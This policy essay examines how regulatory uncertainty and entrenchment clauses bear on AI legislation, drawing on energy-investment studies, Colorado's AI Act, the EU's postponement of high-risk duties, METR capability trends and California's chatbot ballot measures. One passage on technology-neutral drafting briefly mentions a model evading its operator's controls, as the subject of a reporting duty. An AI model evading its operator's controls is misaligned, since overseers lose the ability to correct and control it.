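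*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017), a working paper on the same events, checks whether these plants were simply more reluctant to clean up. They had responded to an earlier sulphur programme much as other plants did. The result also held among companies that ran plants in both groups of states, where the same managers made the decisions. This is the cleanest of the studies because the rule had not changed for anybody, so the difference can't come from losing it. Still, the lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply to those plants as well as less certain, and Dorsey notes that real policy disputes nearly always do both.

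*The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio 2013) examines whether a legislature's past reversals affect how companies respond to its later laws. Many US states required utilities to get a share of their power from renewable sources. Some of those states had earlier passed and then repealed laws restructuring their electricity markets. Fabrizio found that companies invested less in new renewable plants in the states that had repealed these laws. The renewable mandates were still in force there, so losing them can't explain the lower investment. But past reversals are only a rough stand-in for what investors expected, and states that repeal one energy law may differ in other ways that discourage investment. If the finding is right, the cost of a repeal includes both the preparation it wastes and companies' weaker response to later laws.

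Studies of the whole economy have more data, but it is harder for them to separate cause from correlation. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index from how often newspapers write about policy uncertainty, and checked it against human readings of 12,000 articles. Newspapers mention uncertainty more in bad times, when companies invest less anyway. To get around this, they compared firms by the share of their revenue that came from government purchases, as they explained in an LSE blog post (2015). When the index rose, firms with a larger share had more volatile share prices and cut investment and employment more than other firms did.

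The comparison removes shocks that hit every firm equally, but it can't fully rule out that the budget fights behind the policy uncertainty also led contractors to expect smaller orders, which is the lost-subsidy problem again. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

The evidence from climate policy is mixed. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty lowers output and raises prices, and that investment and research spending fall more in firms with greater exposure to climate change. Emissions also fell, which is part of what climate policy is meant to achieve. Brooke Wang found that firms responded to such uncertainty by adopting equipment that reduced their toxic emissions rather than waiting. Wang also found that when uncertainty rose, polluting firms were more likely to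 face penalties from the EPA and lost more of their institutional shareholders, which may explain the response. A firm that fears a stricter rule, or wants to look clean while regulators decide, may spend sooner.

### How far this carries over to AI

The energy studies are about long-lived equipment. Chen estimates that the turbines alone for an average wind farm in 2019 cost $116 million, and a farm runs for about 30 years. Complying with the current state AI laws mostly takes staff time, documents and tests. A company can't recover what it spent on these after a repeal, but the sums are small for the large developers that these laws cover. Because the state laws are so alike, a company could also reuse much of the work if one of them were repealed.

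Most investment in AI also doesn't depend on the rule. A wind farm in 2012 might not have been profitable without the credit, whereas an AI developer trains a new model because it expects customers. The software company in the worked example is more like the wind developer, because its product has no buyers without the rule. The auditors that Illinois will need from 2028 are in a similar position. An audit firm has to recruit and train people in 2027 for a duty that Congress might pre-empt or the state might amend. Uncertainty is likely to hurt these suppliers most, and a shortage of auditors would weaken the law.

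The choice between scrubbers and cleaner coal probably has an equivalent for AI developers. A developer that doubts a rule will last can pay a law firm to write its framework and contractors to run the tests, and it can drop both immediately. A permanent testing team costs more to set up but probably produces better safety work. If developers respond as the coal plants did, they will choose the cheaper option when a rule is unstable, and a regulator who only counts published frameworks won't see the difference.

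AI companies, however, have less to gain than wind farm developers by waiting for a court or legislature to settle a rule. A year is a small part of a wind farm's life, but it can be longer than a leading AI model stays at the top of the market. Companies gain especially little by waiting when the rule applies to a product they want to release now.

All of this is inferred from other industries. AI laws are too recent for anyone to have tracked companies from a law's enactment through its revision and their response, and the two laws that legislatures have changed most can support opposite conclusions.

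### Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024, but in a letter he expressed reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. The act required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects. The act was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

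Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026. A court stayed the act in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that began preparing in 2024 has therefore prepared for three start dates and two sets of duties.

On one reading, the state wasted that preparation and punished the companies that took the act seriously. Those that did nothing turned out to have made the right choice, and they will presumably consider that when deciding how early to prepare for the replacement. Fabrizio found this pattern in electricity. People turned down for a job or a loan by a biased system also lost whatever protection the act would have offered, and its replacement comes 11 months after the original date.

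On the other reading, Colorado corrected an error before it did any harm. The governor had warned from the beginning that the text needed work, so a careful company could have doubted that it would survive and held off on preparing to comply. No company paid a penalty under the old text or had to run its systems under duties that the state was about to drop. Replacing the act in 2028 would have cost far more, because by then companies would have built their procedures around it.

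A legislature could roughly estimate the cost of changing a law. Suppose that 1,000 companies had each spent $100,000 preparing for the old law, and a third of that work was useless under the new one. The waste would be about $33 million. If the new duties cost each company $50,000 a year less to meet, the companies would save $50 million a year, which would cover the waste in eight months. These figures are invented, but a survey of affected companies could supply real ones. The value of the removed duties is harder to estimate, and it matters because lower compliance costs are a gain only if those duties weren't protecting many people.

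The Colorado legislature's delay is harder to defend than its decision. Everyone involved knew in May 2024 that the act would probably change, but companies had to wait two years to learn how. If the legislature had settled the new text in 2025, the same correction would have wasted less. Chen's 14% is a reason not to expect too much from early decisions, but that figure is about a subsidy that companies feared losing, while companies in Colorado struggled mainly because they didn't know what to build.

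### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, and a year later for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

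A company that has already prepared for new duties loses less from a postponement than from a repeal, because its work keeps its value and was only done too early. At an interest rate of 8%, spending $10 million 16 months early costs about $1.1 million. If the EU had repealed the duties, the company could have lost all $10 million. A company that relied on its own interpretation of the duties also risks that the official technical standards may differ from it.

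The main argument for the delay is that the European standards bodies were badly behind schedule in producing those standards. A system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without them, each company would have had to guess what general phrases about data quality or human oversight meant in practice, and some would have had to redo the work later. On this view, the EU corrected a timetable that had become impossible and left the duties themselves largely alone.

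However, the amendment became law six days before the first deadline. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so for eight months companies had to decide whether to keep preparing for a date that would probably move. By the logic of the software example, many should have stopped, and those that continued spent money earlier than they had to. People affected by these systems must wait 16 months longer for the protections. Companies have also seen that a European deadline can move when industry isn't ready, so they have less reason to prepare for the next one.

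The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. In the final text, Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which lets companies plan around them. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies still can't interpret and postponing them again.

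## Deciding which provisions should be hard to change

Legislatures change laws part by part. The EU mostly changed dates, for example, while Colorado rewrote duties. A drafter can therefore decide how hard each part should be to change. Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend any part of an act would make its computation threshold as hard to change as its purpose, although the threshold might be wrong within a year or two and the purpose could hold for decades. The 1976 chemicals act also supports treating parts separately, because its PCB ban aged much better than the rest of the act.

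Most AI statutes have similar parts. A purpose clause states the law's aims. Duties specify what companies must do, such as publish a safety framework or report an accident. Definitions set the meaning of terms like "frontier model", and coverage thresholds set the cut-offs for what the law covers. Technical standards give the detailed tests and methods for carrying out the duties. The statute also sets up institutions to enforce it and penalties for breaking it, and a federal statute may pre-empt state laws.

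For each provision, a drafter can ask how fast its subject changes, whether a rule that is too strict would be worse than one that is too loose, whether the harm from the worse error is reversible, and who would lobby to change the provision.

### How far AI moves between reviews

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure measures how hard the tasks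 are, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, they would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months, or 32 over 18 months. The table compares this with two slower rates that METR (2026) published in January, for the trends since 2019 and since 2023.

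| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 18-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 330-fold | 48-fold |

The fastest rate gives less than twice as much growth as the slowest over 180 days, but about 20 times as much over three years. A drafter can therefore plan a six-month review without knowing the exact rate, but can't say much about what a three-year review will find. Illinois's audit duty starts 18 months after the governor signed the law. At the current rate, the first auditors would be looking at models with time horizons 32 times as long as those of the models legislators knew about.

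The doubling time seems to describe the past fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reran the figures to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

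It is also unclear what a 32-fold increase means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. It reports that at 80% success the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

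The extrapolation is not reliable three years ahead. The best public models have reached a horizon of 27 hours, and 1,000 times that is about 14 years of full-time work. In a January post, METR called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained and most long human projects involve working with other people. The trend is a rough guide for drafting a law on hacking tools, which involves skills close to those METR measures, but a poor guide for a law on hiring software.

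METR's tests show how quickly a technical standard can become outdated. METR released a larger set of tasks in late January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. If a statute had made those tasks the official test in January, the test would have been too easy for the strongest models in just over three months. A duty to test models and publish the results would still have worked.

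### Wording that goes out of date more slowly

Drafters can keep a provision from dating as quickly by describing conduct or harm rather than a particular device. Lawyers call this technology-neutral drafting. New technology often requires no new law. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed machine. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, accepts that technological change often causes legal problems, though not every technology does.

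Neutral wording suits purposes and duties best. A duty to report any incident in which a model evades its operator's controls could survive several changes in how engineers build models. But drafters can only be neutral about changes they can imagine. Bennett Moses wrote that drafters "are limited by foresight", a line that appears in training slides from the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice (CIAJ). Neutral wording can also cover too much. If Congress had defined a recorder in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as any machine that can copy audio, the act would have covered the Rio MP3 player, but also every personal computer, and computer makers would have had to pay royalties and install copy-blocking systems.

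Neutral wording is also usually vaguer, so companies needed official standards to interpret the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. When nobody writes such standards, courts must settle the details case by case. The law's meaning then shifts with each ruling, which may be no easier for companies to plan around than frequent amendments. If amending the duty also takes a two-thirds vote, the legislature will struggle to correct a ruling it dislikes. Where the subject does not change, as with PCBs, a drafter can avoid these problems by being specific.

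### The economic case for some protection

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, argues that simple majorities change laws too often, even when voters are calm and no minority feels especially strongly. The reason is transition costs, meaning what people spend adapting to a new rule. Supporters of a change gain its benefit minus these costs, while opponents lose the value they got from the old rule and bear the costs as well.

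Suppose a rule covers 100 companies, and 60 of them want to replace it. The new rule would be worth $10,000 more to each supporter and $10,000 less to each opponent, and every company would spend $8,000 adapting. The 60 supporters would gain $2,000 each, or $120,000 in total, while the 40 opponents would lose $18,000 each, or $720,000. A majority would support the change even though it would leave the companies $600,000 worse off overall.

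If each company stands to gain or lose b from the policy and adapting costs it t, the change is worth making only if the share of supporters exceeds 1/2 + t/(2b), which is 90% in the example. A two-thirds rule would be about right if adapting cost a third of what each company stood to gain or lose.

This supports deciding separately how hard each part of a law should be to change, because t differs so much between parts. Replacing an annual audit duty means ending contracts and retraining staff, while changing a coverage threshold costs almost nothing for a company far above or below it. But the example leaves out the people an AI law protects. They seldom have to adapt to a stricter rule, so counting them weakens the case for making a law hard to strengthen. Gilbert also thinks entrenchment is unnecessary where the two sides can easily bargain. A few large developers can bargain with a legislature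 much more easily than millions of job applicants can.

An early abstract of Gilbert's article, posted on Election Law Blog, concluded that nearly all laws should be "minimally entrenched" but that the best degree of entrenchment is hard to find. Gilbert counts ordinary veto points as entrenchment, so federal statutes already meet the minimum. Adding a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to amend therefore needs a further reason for each provision it covers.

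Making a law hard to change also makes the changes that do pass smaller. In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), Gilbert imagines three legislators who want to raise a 1% tax, one to 2%, one to 10% and one to 20%. They could settle on 10% by majority vote, but only on about 2% if all three must agree. If each later wants a rate one point higher, they can raise the tax to about 3%, which still leaves two of them unhappy. Gilbert concludes that when opinion keeps moving in one direction, a protected law keeps changing but still lags behind.

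The right computation threshold may also keep falling as training becomes more efficient. A two-thirds rule would probably produce a series of small, late corrections, which is the worst result for companies too. Some costs of adapting are the same however small the change, as when shops have to reprogram their tills for a new sales tax rate. A company that has to rewrite its compliance documents after every amendment would rather have one large correction than five small ones.

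### Making a law easier to strengthen than to weaken

A legislature can also protect a provision in one direction only. *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (Lazarus, 2009) proposed this for climate law. Lazarus, a law professor, called climate change "super wicked" because delay makes it harder to fix, the countries most responsible will suffer least at first, and no government has authority over the whole problem. Because opponents could keep weakening a climate law for years after it passed, Lazarus argued that it should be hard to relax and easy to tighten, and named the two kinds of clause "chutes" and "ladders" after the board game. The proposals included funding regulators through fees so that hostile budget committees couldn't cut off their money, and strict limits that would apply automatically if an agency failed to act. Federal law would also leave more room for stricter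 state laws than for weaker ones.

This reasoning applies to an AI provision only if the drafter knows which error is worse and nobody could undo the harm. A rule requiring safety tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a good candidate for protection against weakening, because other people can copy published weights and no regulator can get them back. A deadline for filing reports is a poor candidate, since the legislature could fix a bad deadline the next year with little harm done.

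Drafters can also be confidently wrong about which error is worse, as Congress was with the Delaney Clause, which kept safer pesticides off the market. An AI rule that is too strict could likewise delay a useful medical system, and patients may never learn that it would have helped them.

The climate proposals have had little testing in practice. Lazarus had assumed that Congress was about to pass a major climate law, but admitted in *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump* (2020) to having underestimated the opposition. Senator John McCain, a long-standing supporter, backed away when he faced a conservative primary challenger, and Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew in April 2010 after Democrats had courted him for more than a year. Lazarus does not blame the proposed clauses for the bill's failure, but a clause that makes a law hard to weaken gives opponents another reason to stop it from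 passing.

Lazarus also had to answer the democratic objection that one generation can't bind the next. Thomas Jefferson believed for this reason that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", while James Madison feared the disorder that too much change would bring. In 2010 Keith Cole, General Motors' director of legislative and regulatory affairs, warned against the law's "dead hand". In *A Reply*, Lazarus (2010) called Cole's comment the most provocative of the three on his article. Lazarus answered the general objection by arguing that these clauses make change harder but not impossible, and that failing to act on climate would leave later generations with fewer choices.

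That answer is much stronger for permanent harms than for anything else. If a legislature makes the size of a fine hard to change, later majorities lose a choice and gain almost nothing. Even where a legislature can legally bind its successors, it needs a better reason to do so than confidence in its own judgment. Entrenching duties to keep records and report incidents is easier to defend, because later legislators will need the information whatever they decide.

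### When the regulated companies shape the first version

An entrenched first AI law may mostly protect the companies that helped write it. Gilbert's 2017 article warns that special interests have a stronger incentive to entrench provisions that suit them than people realise, because entrenchment both delays later changes and makes them smaller. In *Rewriting the Constitution*, Boudreaux and Pritchard model a group's choice between seeking a constitutional amendment and an ordinary statute, which depends on the opposition it expects and the cost of staying organised. A group that can't afford to lobby every year has a reason to prefer a provision that is hard to repeal.

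*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) lists as one feature of such problems that the people causing them also try to solve them. This fits AI well, since the companies that build the most capable models also do much of the safety research and advise legislators.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, takes the objection further. It describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which fear of a new technology leads to brittle special rules that entrench incumbents, and it recommends relying on existing general legal principles instead. This is a fair warning against writing special rules too readily, but courts applying general law mostly act after somebody has been hurt and has sued, which is too late if the harm can't be undone.

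The state frontier AI laws show why it matters whether a clause protects a provision from being weakened or from being strengthened. Several of the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required it. Making the duty to publish one hard to remove would do little harm, but making it hard to strengthen would lock in a standard those companies already meet. A clause that simply requires a two-thirds vote to amend does both, so the drafter would need to add a condition that treats the two kinds of amendment differently, such as a test of the amendment's purpose.

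### Sorting a typical frontier AI statute

The table below shows one way to sort the parts of a frontier AI bill. A legislature that weighed the errors differently would move some rows.

| Part | How fast its subject changes | Worse error, and whether it is permanent | Who would push for change | How hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Slowly | Narrowing them; reversible, but courts may rely on the new wording | Companies that want a narrow reading | Hardest |
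| Main duties | Slowly, if the wording is neutral | Dropping one that prevents permanent harm | Covered developers | Hard to weaken, ordinary vote to strengthen |
| Definitions | Fast for technical terms | Too narrow, so that new systems escape; permanent if one of them causes a disaster | Companies near the edge | Ordinary vote, with technical terms left to an agency |
| Coverage thresholds | Fast | Unclear; too high misses dangerous models, too low burdens small firms | Companies just above the line | Easy, within limits set by statute |
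| Technical standards | Fastest | A stale test that passes unsafe models | Developers, auditors, testing companies | Easiest |
| Institutions | Slowly | Closing an office whose experts take years to replace | Covered developers | Fairly hard |
| Penalties | Slowly, apart from inflation | Too low, so that companies ignore the duties | Covered developers | Ordinary vote, with automatic inflation adjustment |
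| Pre-emption | As fast as the duties that replace state law | Removing state rules and leaving nothing adequate | National companies for it, states against | No harder than the federal duties |

The weakness of sorting provisions this way is that they depend on one another. The duty to buy health insurance stopped mattering once Congress cut the penalty to zero. In an AI law, a legislature could leave a protected safety duty untouched but exempt every existing model from it, either by redefining "frontier model" or by raising the coverage threshold far enough. Making a duty hard to change therefore does little if the provisions it depends on are easy to change.

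Limiting how far the easily changed parts can move is better than protecting everything the duty depends on, which would bring back the frozen numbers that sorting is meant to avoid. The statute could let an agency adjust a definition but forbid it to exempt the most capable models on the market, or allow lower fines but set a minimum at a fixed share of a company's revenue. Before settling on these limits, the drafter should look for the easiest way a hostile legislature or agency could disable each protected duty.

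Pre-emption needs a similar check. If Congress displaces state AI laws and its own standard becomes outdated, the states can't fill the gap, and companies that prefer the weaker rule will lobby to keep it. A drafter can reduce this danger by having the pre-emption end if Congress repeals the federal duty or the agency stops enforcing it.

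## Writing a supermajority amendment clause

A drafter who wants to stop later legislatures from weakening a safety duty can add a sentence requiring a two-thirds vote to amend it. In Congress and most state legislatures, that sentence would probably have no legal force, because a later simple majority could repeal it together with the duty. The requirement is binding where a constitution supports it, which in the United States is mostly when voters pass the law themselves.

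### Whether one legislature can bind the next

The rule that a legislature cannot bind later ones is older than the United States. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century judge whose commentaries taught many early American lawyers, wrote that an Act of Parliament cannot limit the power of later Parliaments. The US Supreme Court took up the idea in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). When two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one. If Congress passed an AI law in 2027 with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to amend it, and the 2029 Congress amended it with 51% of the vote, a judge would almost certainly apply the 2029 text.

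*Fletcher* also shows that a state legislature can get around the rule by making a contract, which binds its successors in a way an ordinary law does not. Land companies had bribed most of Georgia's legislature to sell them a huge area of land cheaply, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not, because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

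Vermeule describes the rule as the standard view in his review of *A Republic of Statutes*, but he had earlier argued against it with Eric Posner, another law professor, in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). Defenders of the rule say that the Constitution gives each new Congress full legislative power, which no earlier Congress can take away. Posner and Vermeule reply that this assumes the conclusion, since the power to pass a law might include the power to decide how hard it will be to repeal. They add that legislatures constrain their successors all the time, by borrowing money that taxpayers repay over 30 years or by approving judges who serve for life. A believable government promise to keep a rule might also attract more investment, as the wind developers' rush to beat each expiry date suggests.

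The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky defended the rule in a 2003 reply. The Constitution itself lists the few decisions that need more than a majority, such as approving treaties and overriding vetoes. A simple majority that added to that list by statute would in effect amend the Constitution without the large majorities that Article V requires. The comparison with debts and judges is also limited, because a bond ties up some money and a judge fills one seat, while an entrenched statute takes a whole policy question away from later majorities.

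John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, writing in the same year, focused on the gap between the votes needed to pass a law and the votes needed to repeal it. If a two-thirds clause were binding, 51 senators could pass a law that could never have won 67 votes and require 67 votes to repeal it. They think entrenchment is sound when a law needs as large a majority to pass as to repeal, as constitutional amendments do.

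Courts have not taken up Posner and Vermeule's proposal. A later majority could ignore a two-thirds clause in an ordinary federal statute and would at most face embarrassment. Each chamber of Congress can also put a voting hurdle in its own rules, because the Constitution lets it set its procedure, but it can later change or waive the rule. In 1995 the House adopted a rule requiring three-fifths of those voting to raise income tax rates, and a simple majority has waived it more than once.

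### The payment board and the water clause

The Affordable Care Act created a board that could order cuts in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, if spending grew too fast. The drafters expected a later Congress to want to abolish the board, so they allowed it to do so only by a resolution introduced from 1 January to 1 February 2017 and passed by three-fifths of all members of each chamber by 15 August 2017.

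Congress missed that deadline but abolished the board anyway in February 2018, through a section of a large budget act. The House passed the act by 240 votes to 186, short of the 261 votes (three-fifths of the House) required under the 2010 law's procedure, but the repeal still took effect. The case is a slightly weak test because no large group was ready to fight for the procedure. The board had never had a member, and the House had voted 307 to 111 to abolish it three months earlier. Still, anyone relying on the procedure would have had to persuade a court to apply the older statute over the newer one.

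New Zealand's Parliament came closer to making a supermajority clause effective. In November 2022 it was debating a bill to move water services from local councils to new public bodies. Eugenie Sage, a Green member, proposed requiring the votes of 60% of all members to repeal the section against privatisation. Parliament's rules require such a clause to pass by the same majority it would impose, which is the condition McGinnis and Rappaport favour. Labour and the Greens together had about 62% of the seats, enough to pass a 60% clause but not one set at 75%, the threshold that protects the country's basic electoral rules.

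Parliament adopted the clause late at night, under urgency, and constitutional lawyers objected within days. New Zealand had reserved entrenchment for election rules. If one government could entrench a disputed policy, the next could entrench its own sentencing or tax laws. The government called the clause a mistake, and Parliament removed it in early December, about two weeks after adopting it.

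A new coalition with about 55% of the seats repealed the whole water law in February 2024. If the clause had survived, the coalition would not have had enough votes to repeal the protected section in the normal way. The section that imposes the 75% rule for elections is not itself protected, so on a literal reading, a simple majority could repeal that section first and the electoral rules afterwards.

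### Laws that voters pass

Arizona's voters approved the medical use of marijuana in 1996, and the legislature blocked most of the measure the next year. In 1998 the voters responded by amending the state constitution. Since then the legislature has not been able to repeal a measure that voters passed, and can amend one only by a three-quarters vote of each chamber and only to further the measure's purposes. An amendment needs 45 of 60 representatives and 23 of 30 senators, so eight senators can block it.

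The rule has not blocked every amendment. In 2010 Arizona voters passed a medical marijuana law that did not require laboratories to check the product for contaminants. The legislature added testing with almost every member in favour, but not until 2019, nearly nine years later. In 2022 voters rejected a proposal to let the legislature amend measures that a court had found partly illegal.

Not every state lets voters impose a supermajority requirement by statute. In 2013 Washington's supreme court struck down a voter-passed law requiring a two-thirds vote for tax increases, because the state constitution lets a simple majority pass a bill, and a statute cannot raise that threshold. The constitution does protect voter-passed laws for two years, during which the legislature needs a two-thirds vote to change them. After that, a simple majority is enough.

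California goes furthest in limiting how legislators can change voter-passed laws, called initiative statutes. Its legislature cannot amend or repeal one unless the voters approve the change or the initiative allows the legislature to act alone. An initiative with no amendment clause is therefore the hardest kind of statute to change, since even a unanimous legislature has to win a statewide vote. A two-thirds clause makes an initiative easier to change than it would be with no clause, but still much harder to change than a law the legislature passed. People arguing about a clause often make only one of these comparisons.

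### Counting the votes

The California Assembly has 80 members and the Senate has 40. A supermajority clause normally counts all members, not just those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The number of votes needed is the number of seats multiplied by the required share, rounded up. The smallest number of members who can block a change is the number of seats minus the votes needed, plus one.

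| Rule | Votes needed, Assembly | Votes needed, Senate | Members who can block, Assembly | Members who can block, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 41 | 21 | 40 | 20 |
| Two-thirds | 54 | 27 | 27 | 14 |
| Seven-eighths | 70 | 35 | 11 | 6 |

Opponents need to block a bill in only one chamber, so the Senate figures matter most. Because California's Senate districts have roughly equal populations, senators representing 35% of the state can stop an amendment under a two-thirds rule, and 15% is enough under a seven-eighths rule.

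Proposition 24, a privacy initiative that California voters passed in 2020, uses the majority rule with a purpose condition. The legislature can amend it with 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate if the change is consistent with and furthers the act's purpose, which includes strengthening consumer privacy. This gives the law the one-way protection that Lazarus wanted for climate rules, without a supermajority. In 2024 the legislature used the clause to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, which a law written in 2020 could hardly have dealt with in detail.

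Proposition 22 passed on the same day. It kept app-based drivers as independent contractors, and the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote of each chamber and subject to a purpose condition. CalMatters reports that the gig companies spent $200 million on the campaign. The initiative also listed types of laws that would count as amendments, including any that would let someone bargain on drivers' behalf. Without that list, the legislature could have passed a separate statute on the subject without the supermajority.

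An appeals court struck down the list in 2023, ruling that judges decide what counts as an amendment, but left the rest of Proposition 22 in place. In 2025 the legislature passed a separate law letting ride-hailing drivers unionise, after a deal that gave Uber and Lyft cheaper insurance requirements. That law needed only a simple majority. The seven-eighths clause still helped the companies considerably, since drivers remained contractors. But a high threshold protects only the subject the law covers, and it gives legislators a strong reason to pass laws on related subjects.

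The right threshold depends partly on how much a change would harm people who have adapted to the rule, as Gilbert argued, and partly on how many seats each party holds. After the 2024 election, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats in California, so Republicans could not block a two-thirds vote by themselves. They needed seven Assembly Democrats or four Democratic senators to vote with them or not vote. In a closely divided legislature, the same clause would let the minority party block amendments by itself.

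### How courts apply a purpose condition

*Amwest v. Wilson* (1995) is the leading California case. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates and required insurers to get approval before raising them. The legislature could amend it with a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes. In 1990 the legislature exempted surety insurance, which guarantees, for example, that a builder will finish a job. The bill had the two-thirds vote, so the court had to decide whether it furthered the proposition's purposes.

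The state supreme court presumed that the legislature had stayed within its power. It would uphold the exemption if, on any reasonable interpretation, it furthered Proposition 103's purposes. Although that test favours the legislature, the exemption failed. Proposition 103 applied to all insurance except the types it listed, and surety was not on the list. Supporters of the exemption argued that surety insurance differed from the policies that had worried voters, but exempting a whole class of insurers from rate control did nothing to advance rate control.

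The legislature cannot settle whether its bill furthers the law's purposes by declaring that it does. It tried this in 2003, when it let car insurers offer a discount to drivers who had kept continuous cover with any company. Drivers without earlier cover would have paid more to fund the discount, though Proposition 103 had barred insurers from holding a lack of earlier cover against anyone. An appeals court struck the change down in 2005.

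For an AI law, *Amwest* suggests that a purpose condition would stop a legislature from exempting a class of models from a safety duty, even with a large majority. It could also block sensible exemptions. If open-weight models below a certain size turned out to be harmless, a court could still rule that exempting them does not further a purpose of testing models. The drafter can reduce this risk by listing proportionate cost as a purpose, but each added purpose gives companies another argument for a weaker rule.

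### California's chatbot initiatives

The AI measure that would have tested these clauses began with two bills. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Among other things, it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that the child advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored and OpenAI lobbyists had opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

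Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, then filed an initiative on 22 October that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and banned smartphones during the school day. The legislature could have amended it by majority vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

OpenAI's competing initiative followed on 5 December. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025), the text submitted to the attorney general, largely copied SB 243. Its main legal effect would have been to make those duties harder to amend. The legislature could amend SB 243, an ordinary statute, with 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. If voters had passed the same duties as an initiative, an amendment would have needed 54 and 27 votes and the governor's signature, and it would have had to be consistent with the measure's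 purposes and further them. One of those purposes was that the law "may be updated as necessary to keep pace with advances in technology". That wording would have helped legislators defend an update in court, but it would not have lowered the number of votes required.

The two sides merged their measures in January 2026. The combined text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have gone well beyond SB 243 by making companies estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop targeting advertising at children. CalMatters reports that the combined text dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. It kept OpenAI's amendment clause word for word, so Common Sense Media gave up the simple-majority rule.

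Critics attacked that clause from the beginning. Senator Steve Padilla had meant SB 243 as a first step and was about to propose stricter age checks. In his office's statement, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he accused OpenAI of trying to freeze the law before anyone could strengthen it. The statement also objected that the initiative would put the protections into the state constitution, and CalMatters described the merged measure the same way. But both versions amended the Business and Professions Code, and the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) lists the merged one as an initiative statute. If it had been a constitutional amendment, every later change would normally have needed another statewide vote.

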